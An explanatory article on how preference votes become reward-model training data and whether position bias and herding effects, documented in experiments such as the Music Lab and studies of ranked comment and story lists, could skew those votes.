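# Position bias in human preference votes, and whether cumulative advantage reaches reward-model training data

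## What are preference votes, reward models and position bias?

A preference vote is one person's recorded choice of the better of two or more answers to the same prompt. AI developers collect these votes because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick which of two answers they prefer. The votes become training data for a reward model, which learns to score answers roughly as the voters would. The developer then trains a chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

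A vote can depend on things other than the answers. An answer may win some votes merely because it comes first on the screen, which is called position bias. On sites that display earlier votes or sort answers by them, an early lead may attract further votes, which is called cumulative advantage. Either effect could end up in a reward model's training data. Which of them is possible in a given dataset depends mostly on how people cast the votes.

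### From a vote to a score

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives a small example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B puts it down to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater (anyone who gives preference votes, paid or unpaid) picks A, and the training record then consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Lambert's *Preference Data* points out that both answers may be right or both wrong. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other. The record doesn't include which answer came first on the screen.

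Real interfaces often record how strongly a rater prefers one response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public Nvidia dataset whose raters choose among six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Raters cannot declare a tie, though they can reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people grade each pair, and the researchers average the three grades that lie closest together and round the result. Grades of −2, −2 and −1 have an average that rounds to −2, so the first response becomes the chosen one. Grades of −1, −1 and +1 have an average that rounds to 0, so the researchers drop the pair from training, as they did with 22% of pairs. Some training methods use the strength of a preference, but almost everyone reduces it to chosen and rejected, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*.

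The step from pairs to scores relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The gap is the log-odds of the vote, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Equal scores mean an even chance, and if A's score is 1 higher than B's, A should get about 73% of the votes.

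To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number, the score. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the training loss from the formula above:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Training adjusts the model to make this quantity small on average across all the pairs.

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted chance of the vote that the rater cast | Loss |
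|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

A single vote always pushes the gap wider, but disagreement between voters stops it from growing forever. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, and 73 choose A and 27 choose B. The average loss is about 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.67 at a gap of 2, so training settles near 1. In effect, the model converts shares of votes into differences in score, whatever produced those shares. If 5 of the 73 people chose A because it came first, the loss treats their votes the same as the others.

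A reward model of this sort is pointwise, meaning that it scores one answer at a time, and its input doesn't include the display order. A pairwise reward model takes two answers together, in some order, and outputs which is better.

### Who votes, and on what

Preference data comes from three main sources, and they differ in ways that matter a good deal here.

| | Paid raters | Volunteers in public arenas | Forum users |
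|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks what the voter sees | The dataset's builder picks the prompt and the answers | The voter writes the prompt; the site draws two models to answer it | Other users write the answers; the site puts them in order |
| Can the voter see earlier votes? | No, where raters work independently | Not on the two answers; a public leaderboard ranks the models | Yes, as a running score |
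| Votes on one item | A few, with the number set in advance | Usually one per pair of answers, thousands per model | No set number; often under ten, occasionally far more |

Preference votes have traditionally come from paid raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 training pairs. Later datasets spread the work across more people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions for some 40,000 pairs, with specialists for science, code and languages other than English. Two different models from a pool of 17 wrote the answers in each pair. Three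 to five people judged each pair independently, and a favorable first vote did not bring it more raters.

Public arenas let voters choose the prompt. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types any question and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie, or says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and, according to Arena's *FAQ*, draws new models after every vote. Because visitors write their own questions, two people rarely judge the same pair of answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in roughly the site's first nine months. The company, then called LMArena, later counted tens of millions of battles.

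Models do accumulate votes, however. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the leaderboard. A version dated April 30, 2026, titled *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allowed the site to show new and leading models more often. A leading model could therefore collect more votes than its rivals, but not necessarily a higher share of wins. Arena reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not skew the scores.

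Arena collects votes to rank models. It also shares some feedback with developers "to help them build better models", according to Arena's *How It Works*, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of that feedback is used to train reward models.

Forum votes differ from other preference data because the voters aren't trying to compare two answers for a machine. People on Reddit or Stack Exchange upvote some replies, downvote a few and skip the rest, and researchers build the pairs afterwards. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, made about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They subtracted each reply's downvotes from its upvotes, counted the questioner's acceptance of a reply as one more upvote, and labelled the reply with the higher total as preferred. The label thus compares totals from two groups of voters that may barely overlap, and possibly no one ever compared the two replies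 directly. Most replies had fewer than ten upvotes and many had none, so one or two early voters can decide which reply counts as better.

The forums also display the running score and use it to arrange the page. By default, Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, puts the highest-scoring answer at the top.

### A tilt that stays put and a lead that grows

Position bias is the tendency to choose an answer because of where or when it appears. For a pair of answers its size is easy to write into the Bradley–Terry formula. If A comes first, then

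P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + δ),

where δ, the order effect, is the log-odds that first place adds. When A comes second, the sign of δ flips. A negative δ means a pull towards the second answer, and there is a hint of that in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the second response won about five percentage points more often than the first. Wang and colleagues caution that stronger models may simply have landed in second place more often.

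A social signal is a display of what earlier people chose, such as a vote count. Herding is a change in a person's choice caused by such a signal. Cumulative advantage, often called "rich get richer", is a process in which the votes an item already has raise its chance of getting more, independently of its quality. Herding can drive cumulative advantage but can also occur without it. For example, a fake vote count that never changed might sway every voter by the same amount, but new votes would not increase its influence.

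Position bias can occur even when raters don't see each other's votes. If two answers are equally good, A is always shown first, and δ is 0.2, each rater picks A with probability σ(0.2), or about 55%. That probability is the same for the first rater and the thousandth because neither knows what anyone else chose. After 1,000 votes, A leads by roughly 550 to 450. If half the raters see B first instead, the expected result is 500 votes each.

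Now suppose that there is no order effect, but every rater sees the tally of earlier votes. Suppose also that each rater picks A with probability equal to A's share of the votes so far, counting one imaginary vote for each answer at the start. The first rater picks A with probability 1/2. If that rater picks A, the second picks A with probability 2/3, and if the second also picks A, the third does so with probability 3/4. If the first rater picks B instead, the second picks A with probability only 1/3. The first rater's random choice changes the odds for every later rater, even though the answers are the same.

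Repeating the vote in several parallel worlds can distinguish the two processes. These worlds are separate groups that vote on the same items from the same start without seeing one another's votes. With the fixed tilt, A gets close to 55% in every large world, while with the visible tally, A may win by a wide margin in one world and B in the next. Most preference datasets come from a single world, so they don't allow this comparison.

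Position bias and cumulative advantage are easy to confuse in a single run of voting, since both leave one answer ahead for reasons other than merit. Even a fixed position bias can look like cumulative advantage on a chart of raw counts. If answer A has a constant expected share of 55%, its expected lead grows from one vote after ten raters to 100 votes after a thousand. Looking at shares helps, but a final tally of 550 to 450 could come from a small position bias, an early lead that grew, or a slightly better answer.

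Position bias is a bigger problem in ranked lists, where it can contribute to cumulative advantage. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) treat the chance of a vote as visibility (the chance that someone looks at an item in its position) times appeal (the chance that they vote for it once they have looked). When a rater compares two answers, order biases the choice even though the rater can be expected to read both, while in a long list it largely determines which items people read at all. If a site sorts by score, votes move an item up, the higher position brings more readers, and more readers bring more votes. This happens even if the site hides all vote counts and nobody is influenced by other people's opinions. Hogg and Lerman therefore argue that order alone can explain much of the inequality that earlier work, such as the Music Lab experiment on songs,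 attributed to social influence.

The same problem arises in building training data. The Human Preferences Dataset from Stanford contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. Its creators knew that earlier comments collect more votes because they are visible for longer, so they aimed to keep a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. This rules out longer visibility as the reason a comment won. As the creators acknowledge, it does not rule out herding, because the next reader can also see the score of a late comment that has received a few quick upvotes.

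## What did experiments on ranked lists find?

The best evidence on herding and cumulative advantage comes from experiments in which people chose songs, comments or news stories rather than AI answers. In these settings, researchers can hide the vote counts from some people or run several copies of the same list, each collecting its own votes. Nearly all of these experiments found that visible votes attract more votes. Researchers disagree about how often this keeps a worse item ahead of a better one, and about how much of the effect comes from the vote counts rather than the order of the list.

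### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from another site popular with American teenagers. A visitor who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. The site assigned some visitors at random to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight parallel worlds, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Each world had about 700 participants, and the independent group had about 1,400.

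Members of the independent group couldn't copy one another, so a song's share of their downloads shows how well it does without any social signal. Salganik and colleagues use this share to measure a song's quality. Strictly, it measures popularity among people who chose alone, but no better measure of quality exists for pop songs.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different menus. In the unsorted version, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the sorted version, they appeared in a single column, with each world's most downloaded song at the top. The independent group for the sorted version also saw a single column, but in random order and without download counts.

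Visitors used the counts. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that in the unsorted version, about 20% of visitors played the song then leading in their world, and about 7% played a song of average popularity. In the sorted version, the figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

To see what this did to the market as a whole, the researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient:

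G = (1 / 2S) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ|,

where S is the number of songs and mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads in a world. G is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has all the downloads. Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and then over all songs. For the independent group, the researchers split its members at random into two halves and compared those.

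| | Independent group | Worlds with counts, random order | Worlds with counts, sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | About 0.2 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability (percentage points of market share) | About 0.45 | About 0.8 | About 1.3 |

The ranges for inequality come from Salganik and Watts. The approximate values for unpredictability come from *Of Songs and Men*, in which Borghesi and Bouchaud fitted a mathematical model of herding to the results. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.3 percentage points between a song's shares in two worlds is large. In both versions, the worlds with counts were more unequal and less predictable than the independent group, by margins that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The evidence that sorting made outcomes even less predictable is weaker. Salganik and Watts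 estimate that it increased unpredictability by about 50%, with a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Quality still mattered, because the best songs never failed outright in any world and the weakest never became big hits, but a song in between could finish nearly anywhere. The average ranking of the songs also hardly changed between the two versions (correlation 0.93), and sorting mostly widened the gaps between popular and unpopular songs.

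The counts seem to have worked mainly by changing which songs people played. In the unsorted version, according to totals reported by Salganik and colleagues, people downloaded about 30% of the songs they played in the worlds with counts and 29% in the independent group. The median visitor played one song and downloaded nothing, so most people never compared the song they heard with the other 47, unlike someone reading two answers side by side.

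### Planted popularity

If an early lead can make a song more popular, a fake lead should be able to as well. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants and 48 unknown songs. They let real download counts build up and then, in two worlds, reversed the ranking. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. From then on, visitors added real downloads to the false counts.

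For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. However, because the list was sorted, the inversion gave each promoted song an undeserved position as well as a false count.

A smaller intervention on a real website also had a lasting effect. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers randomly gave some comments an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote, and left a control group alone. Randomization was essential because a high score may mean either that a comment is good or that its early upvotes attracted more.

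The artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment. This is a relative increase, for example from 50 in 1,000 readers to 66. Readers did not cast extra downvotes to compensate, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average than those of the control group. But after an artificial downvote, readers tended to correct the score. The size of the upward effect varied by topic. Taylor's blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* describes the result as path dependence, meaning that the final score depends partly on which votes happened to come early.

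This is very direct evidence of cumulative advantage, because one vote unrelated to the comment's merit led to more real votes. The process can also be lopsided, since false praise had a lasting effect and false blame mostly did not.

### Counts and order together

The sorted Music Lab menu showed each song's download count and gave songs with more downloads better positions on the page. Salganik and colleagues describe sorting as a stronger form of social influence, but a better position could have brought a song more listeners even among visitors who ignored the counts. The share of visitors who were female also differed, at 36% in the unsorted version and 74% in the sorted one, though the researchers doubt that this had much effect.

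In the unsorted version, a song's position did not depend on its downloads. Inequality still rose, so the download counts must have had some effect of their own. Inequality rose further when the songs were sorted by downloads, but the Music Lab results don't show how much of that further rise came from the counts and how much from the order. Separating the two effects would require a list sorted by popularity with the counts hidden.

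Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested several ways of ordering a list, including by popularity, using science stories instead of songs. Even without counts, sorting by popularity made the results highly variable and unpredictable because it kept directing readers to the same few stories.

Hogg and Lerman's later experiment separated the effects of list order and vote counts. They recruited 1,708 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each $0.12. The workers saw titles and summaries of 100 science stories and recommended those they thought reported important topics. They could click through to the full text, but most didn't. Anyone who tried to finish with fewer than five votes or clicks got a message asking for five recommendations. At that rate of pay, workers had a reason to finish quickly,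 which is relevant to the later discussion of paid raters.

Hogg and Lerman used three orders:

- A fixed order showed everyone the same list.
- A random order gave each worker a new list.
- An activity order put the story with the most recent vote at the top, so every vote moved a story up but the total number of votes did not matter.

They ran the fixed and activity orders both with and without vote counts, and the random order only without them. They ran two parallel worlds for each condition in which earlier votes could affect later workers.

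The random order made it possible to estimate from the votes how visible each position was and how appealing each story was. A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. Multiplying visibility by appeal gave the expected number of votes for any story in any position when no vote counts were shown. Once workers could see the counts, any systematic departure from that number would be the effect of the social signal.

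Position had the largest effect. The top quarter of positions had about four times the visibility of the bottom quarter, and the most appealing quarter of stories had about three times the appeal of the least appealing quarter. After adjustment for position and appeal, stories with the highest counts received about twice as many votes as stories with the lowest. Hogg and Lerman conclude that the social signal mattered about half as much as content or position.

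The factor of two describes only a few unusually popular stories, though. The four groups divided the range of counts into equal slices, and few stories reached the upper ones. Of the 81,300 times that a worker saw a story with a count, about 94% fell in the lowest slice and only 165 in the highest. There was also no sign that workers responded more strongly as the counts grew. The first 100 workers in each world, who saw only small counts, reacted to differences between counts about as much as later workers did.

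Even so, the counts made the outcome more unequal under both orders. For the fixed order, Hogg and Lerman checked this by drawing 1,000 resamples of the workers who had seen no counts. Inequality in these resamples never reached the level of either world with counts.

| Order of stories | Vote counts | Workers | Correlation of votes between two worlds | Correlation of votes with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
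| Fixed | Hidden | 217 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Fixed | Shown | 192 and 211 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Activity | Hidden | 286 and 193 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Activity | Shown | 200 and 210 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

For the fixed order without counts, the researchers ran only one world and split it at random, since earlier votes could not have affected later ones. Showing the counts did not significantly change how well two worlds agreed. Under the activity order, agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.63, which resembles the Music Lab's unpredictability, but with only two worlds in each condition the drop could easily be chance.

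The fixed order also shows why comparing parallel worlds cannot reveal a position bias that is the same in all of them. Results agreed more closely across worlds under the fixed order than under the activity order, but they matched the stories' appeal much less closely. Everyone had seen the same stories at the top, so the results were skewed the same way in every world.

The last column also has the most favorable results for social signals. Counts did not measurably weaken the match between votes and appeal under either order, and workers needed about 20% less time. Hogg and Lerman interpret this as a gain in efficiency, because the counts directed effort towards worthwhile stories. Under the fixed order, the drop from 0.45 to 0.34 was not statistically significant, but it would matter if it were real, and an experiment of this size can't rule it out.

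### Attention or judgment

Counts could attract votes by leading people to look at an item they would otherwise have skipped, or by making them think better of an item they would have looked at anyway. Only the second effect could matter much when someone has both options in full view.

Hogg and Lerman found some evidence that seeing counts changed workers' judgment of stories. Workers who clicked through to a full story recommended it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them. Part of that rise might have come from a better choice of stories, because workers who clicked at all opened an average of only 2.5 stories when they saw counts and 4.3 when they didn't. Hogg and Lerman therefore compared each story's recommendation rate after a click with and without counts, and most stories had a higher rate with counts. Averaged over stories, the rate was 65% for those with below-median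 counts and 75% for those with above-median counts.

This rules out the explanation that workers simply clicked on better stories, but it doesn't quite rule out a difference in who clicked. If counts discouraged casual clicks, the people who still opened a story may have been those already inclined to recommend it. In the Music Lab totals, listening led to a download about equally often with and without counts, which also suggests that any effect on judgment is smaller than the effect on attention.

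Other results point the same way. Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted Music Lab with 2,930 new participants, who were older and more international, in two worlds and an independent group. Success was again more unequal and less predictable where people saw the counts. But these participants played about seven songs each, twice as many as before, and the unpredictability seemed to be lower than in the earlier sorted version. The researchers suspect that good songs had less chance of going unnoticed. (There was also more sign of an effect on judgment here: a listen led to a download 19% of the time with counts and 14% without.)

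An experiment by Antenore and colleagues offered only ten songs, in a supervised computer room, and found no effect of social influence. In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the short list, since everyone could try every song and nobody needed the counts as a shortcut. They also point out that people in a supervised room concentrate more than people browsing at home. A single null result can't decide between these explanations, but both suggest that people herd when they have too much to look at.

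Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with pictures of imaginary animals, which an image-generating model had made by blending real species. Visitors voted for the ones they liked by "feeding" them. The site divided 549 voters among 16 parallel worlds. Each combination of layout (a ranked list or a cloud of pictures) and vote visibility (visible or hidden) had four worlds. In the list, visible votes raised the estimated Gini coefficient from about 0.62 to 0.70, and the average gap in an image's vote share between worlds from about 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The pattern was similar in the cloud.

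Voters in the worlds with visible votes also developed different tastes. In the worlds where people voted independently, they tended to settle on animals with eyes, a head and dog-like features, while voters in several of the visible-vote worlds preferred underwater creatures with no face.

Encouragingly, the Music Lab's pattern also appeared in a very different medium, where people can judge an item at a glance. But the experiment was small, with 2,370 votes, or about 150 per world, and the researchers stopped before reaching the 1,000 people they had planned for. They also used a different measure of unpredictability from the one in their registered plan. The experiment also had a version of the Music Lab's confound. In the worlds with visible votes, the site drew popular animals larger, so a vote made an image easier to notice as well as adding to its count.

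### Does a false lead correct itself?

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that a worse item usually can't stay ahead as long as people remain free to choose the better one. Suppose A is the worse of two options, meaning fewer people would pick it if they chose alone. For A to keep its lead, the next person must choose A with a probability at least as high as A's share of the votes so far. If the probability is lower, each new vote tends to reduce that share, which weakens the signal to later voters.

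Van de Rijt gives an example in which 15% of people would choose A over B on their own, but by chance 95% of the early voters chose A. If later voters give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, they choose A 55% of the time, which is halfway between 15% and 95%. Once there are as many later voters as early ones, A's overall share has fallen to 75%. The next voters see a smaller majority for A and choose it less than half the time, and A's share keeps falling until B takes the lead.

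The visible tally in the previous section, where each rater picked A with a probability equal to its share of the votes, is exactly on the borderline, so nothing pulls the vote back towards quality. Van de Rijt claims that real people copy less than that. In one experiment the paper reviews, 67% of participants signed a petition that had more than a million signatures, and 62% signed one that had fewer than 100. The effect is real but far too small to preserve such a lead.

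The paper also reanalyses the Music Lab by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlating each half with the songs' quality. If early accidents locked in, the correlation should not improve. It rose in 15 of the 16 worlds and fell in the other, which was a sorted one. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the unsorted version and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the sorted one. Random samples of downloads from the independent groups show how high the correlation could go with that many downloads. For the later half, these samples reached 0.79 for the unsorted version and 0.75 for the sorted one, so the unsorted worlds had nearly reached that level, while the sorted worlds were still some way below it.

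Salganik and Watts had drawn a different conclusion from the same data. Their curves for inequality and unpredictability flattened well before the end, and they expected that more visitors would have changed little. The two readings are compatible up to a point. Salganik and Watts measured gaps in market share using total downloads, which always include the early choices. Van de Rijt looks at later choices separately and asks only whether the songs come in the right order. Social influence could permanently exaggerate a good song's lead without putting a bad song above it, and van de Rijt accepts that it often exaggerates such leads.

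The inverted rankings of 2008 recovered in a similar way. The inversion had promoted the weaker song in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and that song's advantage later shrank in all 20. Among the later visitors, the song that had fallen from first place to last already drew more downloads than the one that had replaced it, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. In the meantime, according to Epstein and colleagues' summary, the inversion weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced the total number of downloads.

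None of the earlier experiments had run long enough to show a full recovery, so van de Rijt ran a new one, which is also the closest of them to a preference vote. On Mechanical Turk, 5,068 people earned a dollar each for making seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two environmental proposals. The computer randomized the positions of the two options. Among people who saw no vote counts, the less popular option, A, got between 31% and 41% of the votes. Other people saw vote counts that falsely started with about 93% for A.

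The head start had a strong effect on the first 100 voters, who chose A about half the time. The effect then faded, and B ended up ahead on all seven questions. Over the whole run, people who saw the counts chose A more often than people who didn't, but by less than two percentage points on average.

This is hard to reconcile with the news-site experiment, in which readers left false upvotes uncorrected. The form of the vote may explain some of the difference. When people must choose between two options, everyone who prefers B votes against A, but a reader unimpressed by an overrated comment can scroll past without changing its score. Van de Rijt's review doesn't reanalyse the news-site experiment, so the disagreement is unresolved.

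Correction also takes time. After 100 voters in van de Rijt's experiment, the two options were about level, although B was clearly more popular among people who saw no counts. A forum reply's false lead is usually much smaller, perhaps a vote or two, but most of the Stack Exchange replies described earlier had fewer than ten upvotes in all, so voting there may end before any correction begins.

Correction can fail altogether when popularity decides what people see. In a further condition, van de Rijt showed each person only the options that two randomly drawn earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, the person never saw B, and the computer recorded a vote for A. A then kept its majority on two of the seven questions, one about an election and one about green ideas, and the share of people who saw B shrank towards zero. Van de Rijt regards ordinary sorted lists as a much milder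 case, because readers can still scroll down and adjacent items get nearly equal attention, which lets a better item overtake the one above it.

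## What makes an early lead in votes grow?

Van de Rijt's defence of sorted lists relies on neighbouring items getting nearly equal attention. A simple model shows how close to equal that attention must be. In it, a lead grows when votes improve an item's position or raise its visible count, and later visitors respond to that change strongly enough to outweigh any difference in quality.

### Visibility times appeal

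Hogg and Lerman write the chance that a visitor votes for story s in position p as

P(vote) = v_p × r_s,

where v_p is the visibility of the position and r_s is the appeal of the story. Votes alone can't determine both numbers, because doubling every visibility and halving every appeal gives the same predictions. Hogg and Lerman therefore set the visibility of the top position to 1 and measured the others against it.

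The formula assumes that all visitors have the same tastes, that position has no effect on judgment, and that looking at one story doesn't make anyone more or less likely to look at another. The last assumption isn't quite true, since workers who acted on one story were more likely to act on a story near it. Even so, a model fitted to one experiment correctly predicted people's overall behavior in new experiments.

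Online advertisers often use the same formula, with a link's relevance in place of appeal, according to *Optimizing Expected Profit in a Multinomial Logit Model with Position Bias* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2014). The alternative is a cascade model, in which people start at the top and look at the next link only if they didn't choose the one before. An item's visibility then depends on which items are above it as well as on its position.

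Suppose two answers to a question have appeal 0.4 and 0.5, where appeal is the probability that someone who reads an answer votes for it. Every visitor reads the top answer, one in five also reads the lower one, and visitors can vote for either, both or neither. If the weaker answer is on top, 100 visitors give it about 40 votes and give the better answer about 10 (100 × 0.2 × 0.5). If each visitor sees the answers in random order, about 60 visitors read each answer, so the weaker one gets about 24 votes and the better one about 30.

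The weaker answer's 40-to-10 lead comes from position bias alone, since the lead would be the same if an editor had put that answer on top and left it there.

### From votes back to position

Now suppose the site puts the answer with more votes on top, hides the counts and orders ties at random. While the weaker answer leads, a new visitor lengthens its lead with probability 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9, a vote for it and none for the other) and shortens it with probability 0.06 (0.1 × 0.6). By a standard result on random walks, the chance that a one-vote lead ever disappears is 0.06 / 0.36, or one in six, and for a two-vote lead it is one in 36. The better answer is less likely to lose a lead, but if both answers start with no votes, the weaker one ends up permanently ahead in about 41% of parallel worlds. With a random order, the weaker answer would eventually fall behind in all of them.

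The weaker answer can expect to keep its lead whenever

v_top × r_weaker > v_lower × r_better.

In the example, the two sides are 0.4 and 0.1. The better answer would be expected to catch up if more than 80% of visitors read the lower position. If only 20% do, no answer in that position would be expected to catch up, because its appeal would have to exceed 2, and appeal is a probability, which can't exceed 1.

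So van de Rijt may be right about lists in which attention falls gently from one place to the next. But in the 100-story lists that Lerman and Hogg sorted by popularity, the order hardly changed after about the first 50 users, which made it hard for an appealing story lower down to reach the top. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, votes in one world had no statistically significant correlation with votes in the other. A longer run might have given good stories time to climb, but many real lists don't run that long.

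*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, 2020) reports a similar threshold from an experiment with two ranked options whose quality the researchers could vary. In a model based on the results, ranking by popularity guarantees that the better option eventually reaches the top only if the difference in quality is large enough.

When answers are sorted by votes, a lead of one vote earns the same position, and so the same advantage, as a lead of a thousand. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) proves that the long-run averages in a broad class of such systems converge, though not necessarily to the same values each time. In the two-answer example, the weaker answer's share of the votes approaches 80% in runs where it stays on top and 14% in the others.

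### The pull of the count

A visible count adds a second term. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, modelled the Music Lab as a series of plays, each followed by a decision whether to download. The chance that the next play goes to song i is

P(play i) = v_i (αA_i + D_i) / Σ_j v_j (αA_j + D_j),

where v_i is the visibility of the song's current position, D_i is its download count, and A_i is the pull of its title, measured by its share of plays among people who saw no counts. The listener then downloads the song with probability q_i, its quality. (Krumme and colleagues call A_i "appeal", but q_i is closer to appeal in Hogg and Lerman's sense.)

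The constant α sets how much the titles matter compared with the counts. Since the title shares add up to 1, the counts matter as much as the titles once a world has collected α downloads. The best-fitting α was 900 for the unsorted Music Lab and 200 for the sorted one. Each world ended with about 1,000 downloads, at which point the counts mattered slightly more than the titles in the unsorted version and about five times as much in the sorted one.

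With these values, simulations gave average Gini coefficients of 0.40 for the unsorted worlds and 0.52 for the sorted ones, while the real worlds averaged 0.35 and 0.51. Krumme and colleagues chose α to reproduce the observed inequality and unpredictability, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. The simulations do show that a simple feedback rule is enough to produce such results.

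The model can also simulate the sorted market for far longer than the experiment lasted. After 100,000 plays instead of 2,500, listeners downloaded 51 songs per 100 plays, up from 39, so they were finding better songs. But the gap in a song's market share between worlds fell only from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.8. Without social influence, it fell to about 1% of its earlier size. This fits the compromise between van de Rijt's view and that of Salganik and Watts, since quality matters more over time but early luck still has a lasting effect.

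Krumme and colleagues also conclude that the counts affected only what people played, not what they thought of the songs. One of their reasons, that the appeal of a song's title was unrelated to the song's quality, is weak because they measured both in the independent group, where nobody saw a count. The nearly equal download rates with and without counts are better evidence.

### How strong the response has to be

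A visible count doesn't always protect a false lead. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) raises each item's share of past purchases to a power r, which measures the strength of the social signal. For two answers with vote totals d_A and d_B, the odds that the next vote goes to A are

(v_A q_A / v_B q_B) × (d_A / d_B)^r.

Suppose the same two answers, with quality 0.4 and 0.5, are now equally visible, and the weaker one has collected 80% of the votes.

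| Strength of the signal (r) | Chance that the next vote goes to the weaker answer | Where its share of the votes is heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 44% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 39% |
| 1 | 76% | 0% |
| 2 | 93% | 100% |

At every strength of influence up to 1, the chance that the next vote goes to the weaker answer is below 80%, so its false lead shrinks. At 0.5, the weaker answer ends up with a smaller share than it would have without any influence, because people are copying a crowd that mostly prefers the other answer. At 2, the outcome depends on luck. If the weaker answer's share rises above about 56%, it tends to keep growing until it has nearly all the votes, and below that level it tends to fall to nothing.

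So early votes can decide the winner only when r is above 1, as long as the order of the items never changes. In simulations of 50 songs with r = 1.25, different songs took over the market in different runs. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) finds the same threshold for websites. The gap in expected clicks between two equally informative sites grows once "attention bias", the strength of readers' preference for highly ranked results, exceeds 1.

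The experiments on ranked lists suggest that people respond to counts alone more weakly than this. Workers in Hogg and Lerman's experiment did not react more strongly as counts grew, and voters in van de Rijt's abandoned a false majority. Sorting is different because a tiny lead can make an item much more visible. Market shares can also take a long time to settle. In simulations with only five songs and r at 0.5 or below, they took around 10,000 visits.

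### Where the loop breaks

All these models share a feedback loop from votes to the display and back to votes. It lets an early lead grow only under three conditions:

- The order or a visible count depends on the votes that an item already has.
- The same item goes on collecting votes.
- Visitors' attention or judgment responds to the order or the count.

The two-answer example shows what happens to an early lead for the weaker answer under different designs, all with hidden counts.

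| Order | Who reads the lower answer | Votes from the next 100 visitors (weaker, better) | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes on top | One in five | 40, 10 | It grows, because the top position brings more readers |
| Random | One in five | 24, 30 | It shrinks, because the order ignores earlier votes |
| Most votes on top | Everyone | 40, 50 | It shrinks, because position can't change what people read |
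| Latest vote on top | One in five | Roughly 22, 33 on average | It shrinks, because one vote for the other answer reverses the order |

Sorting by votes can make an early lead grow even if vote counts are hidden, and showing the counts can do so even if the order ignores votes. A site therefore has to drop both to make its display independent of earlier votes.

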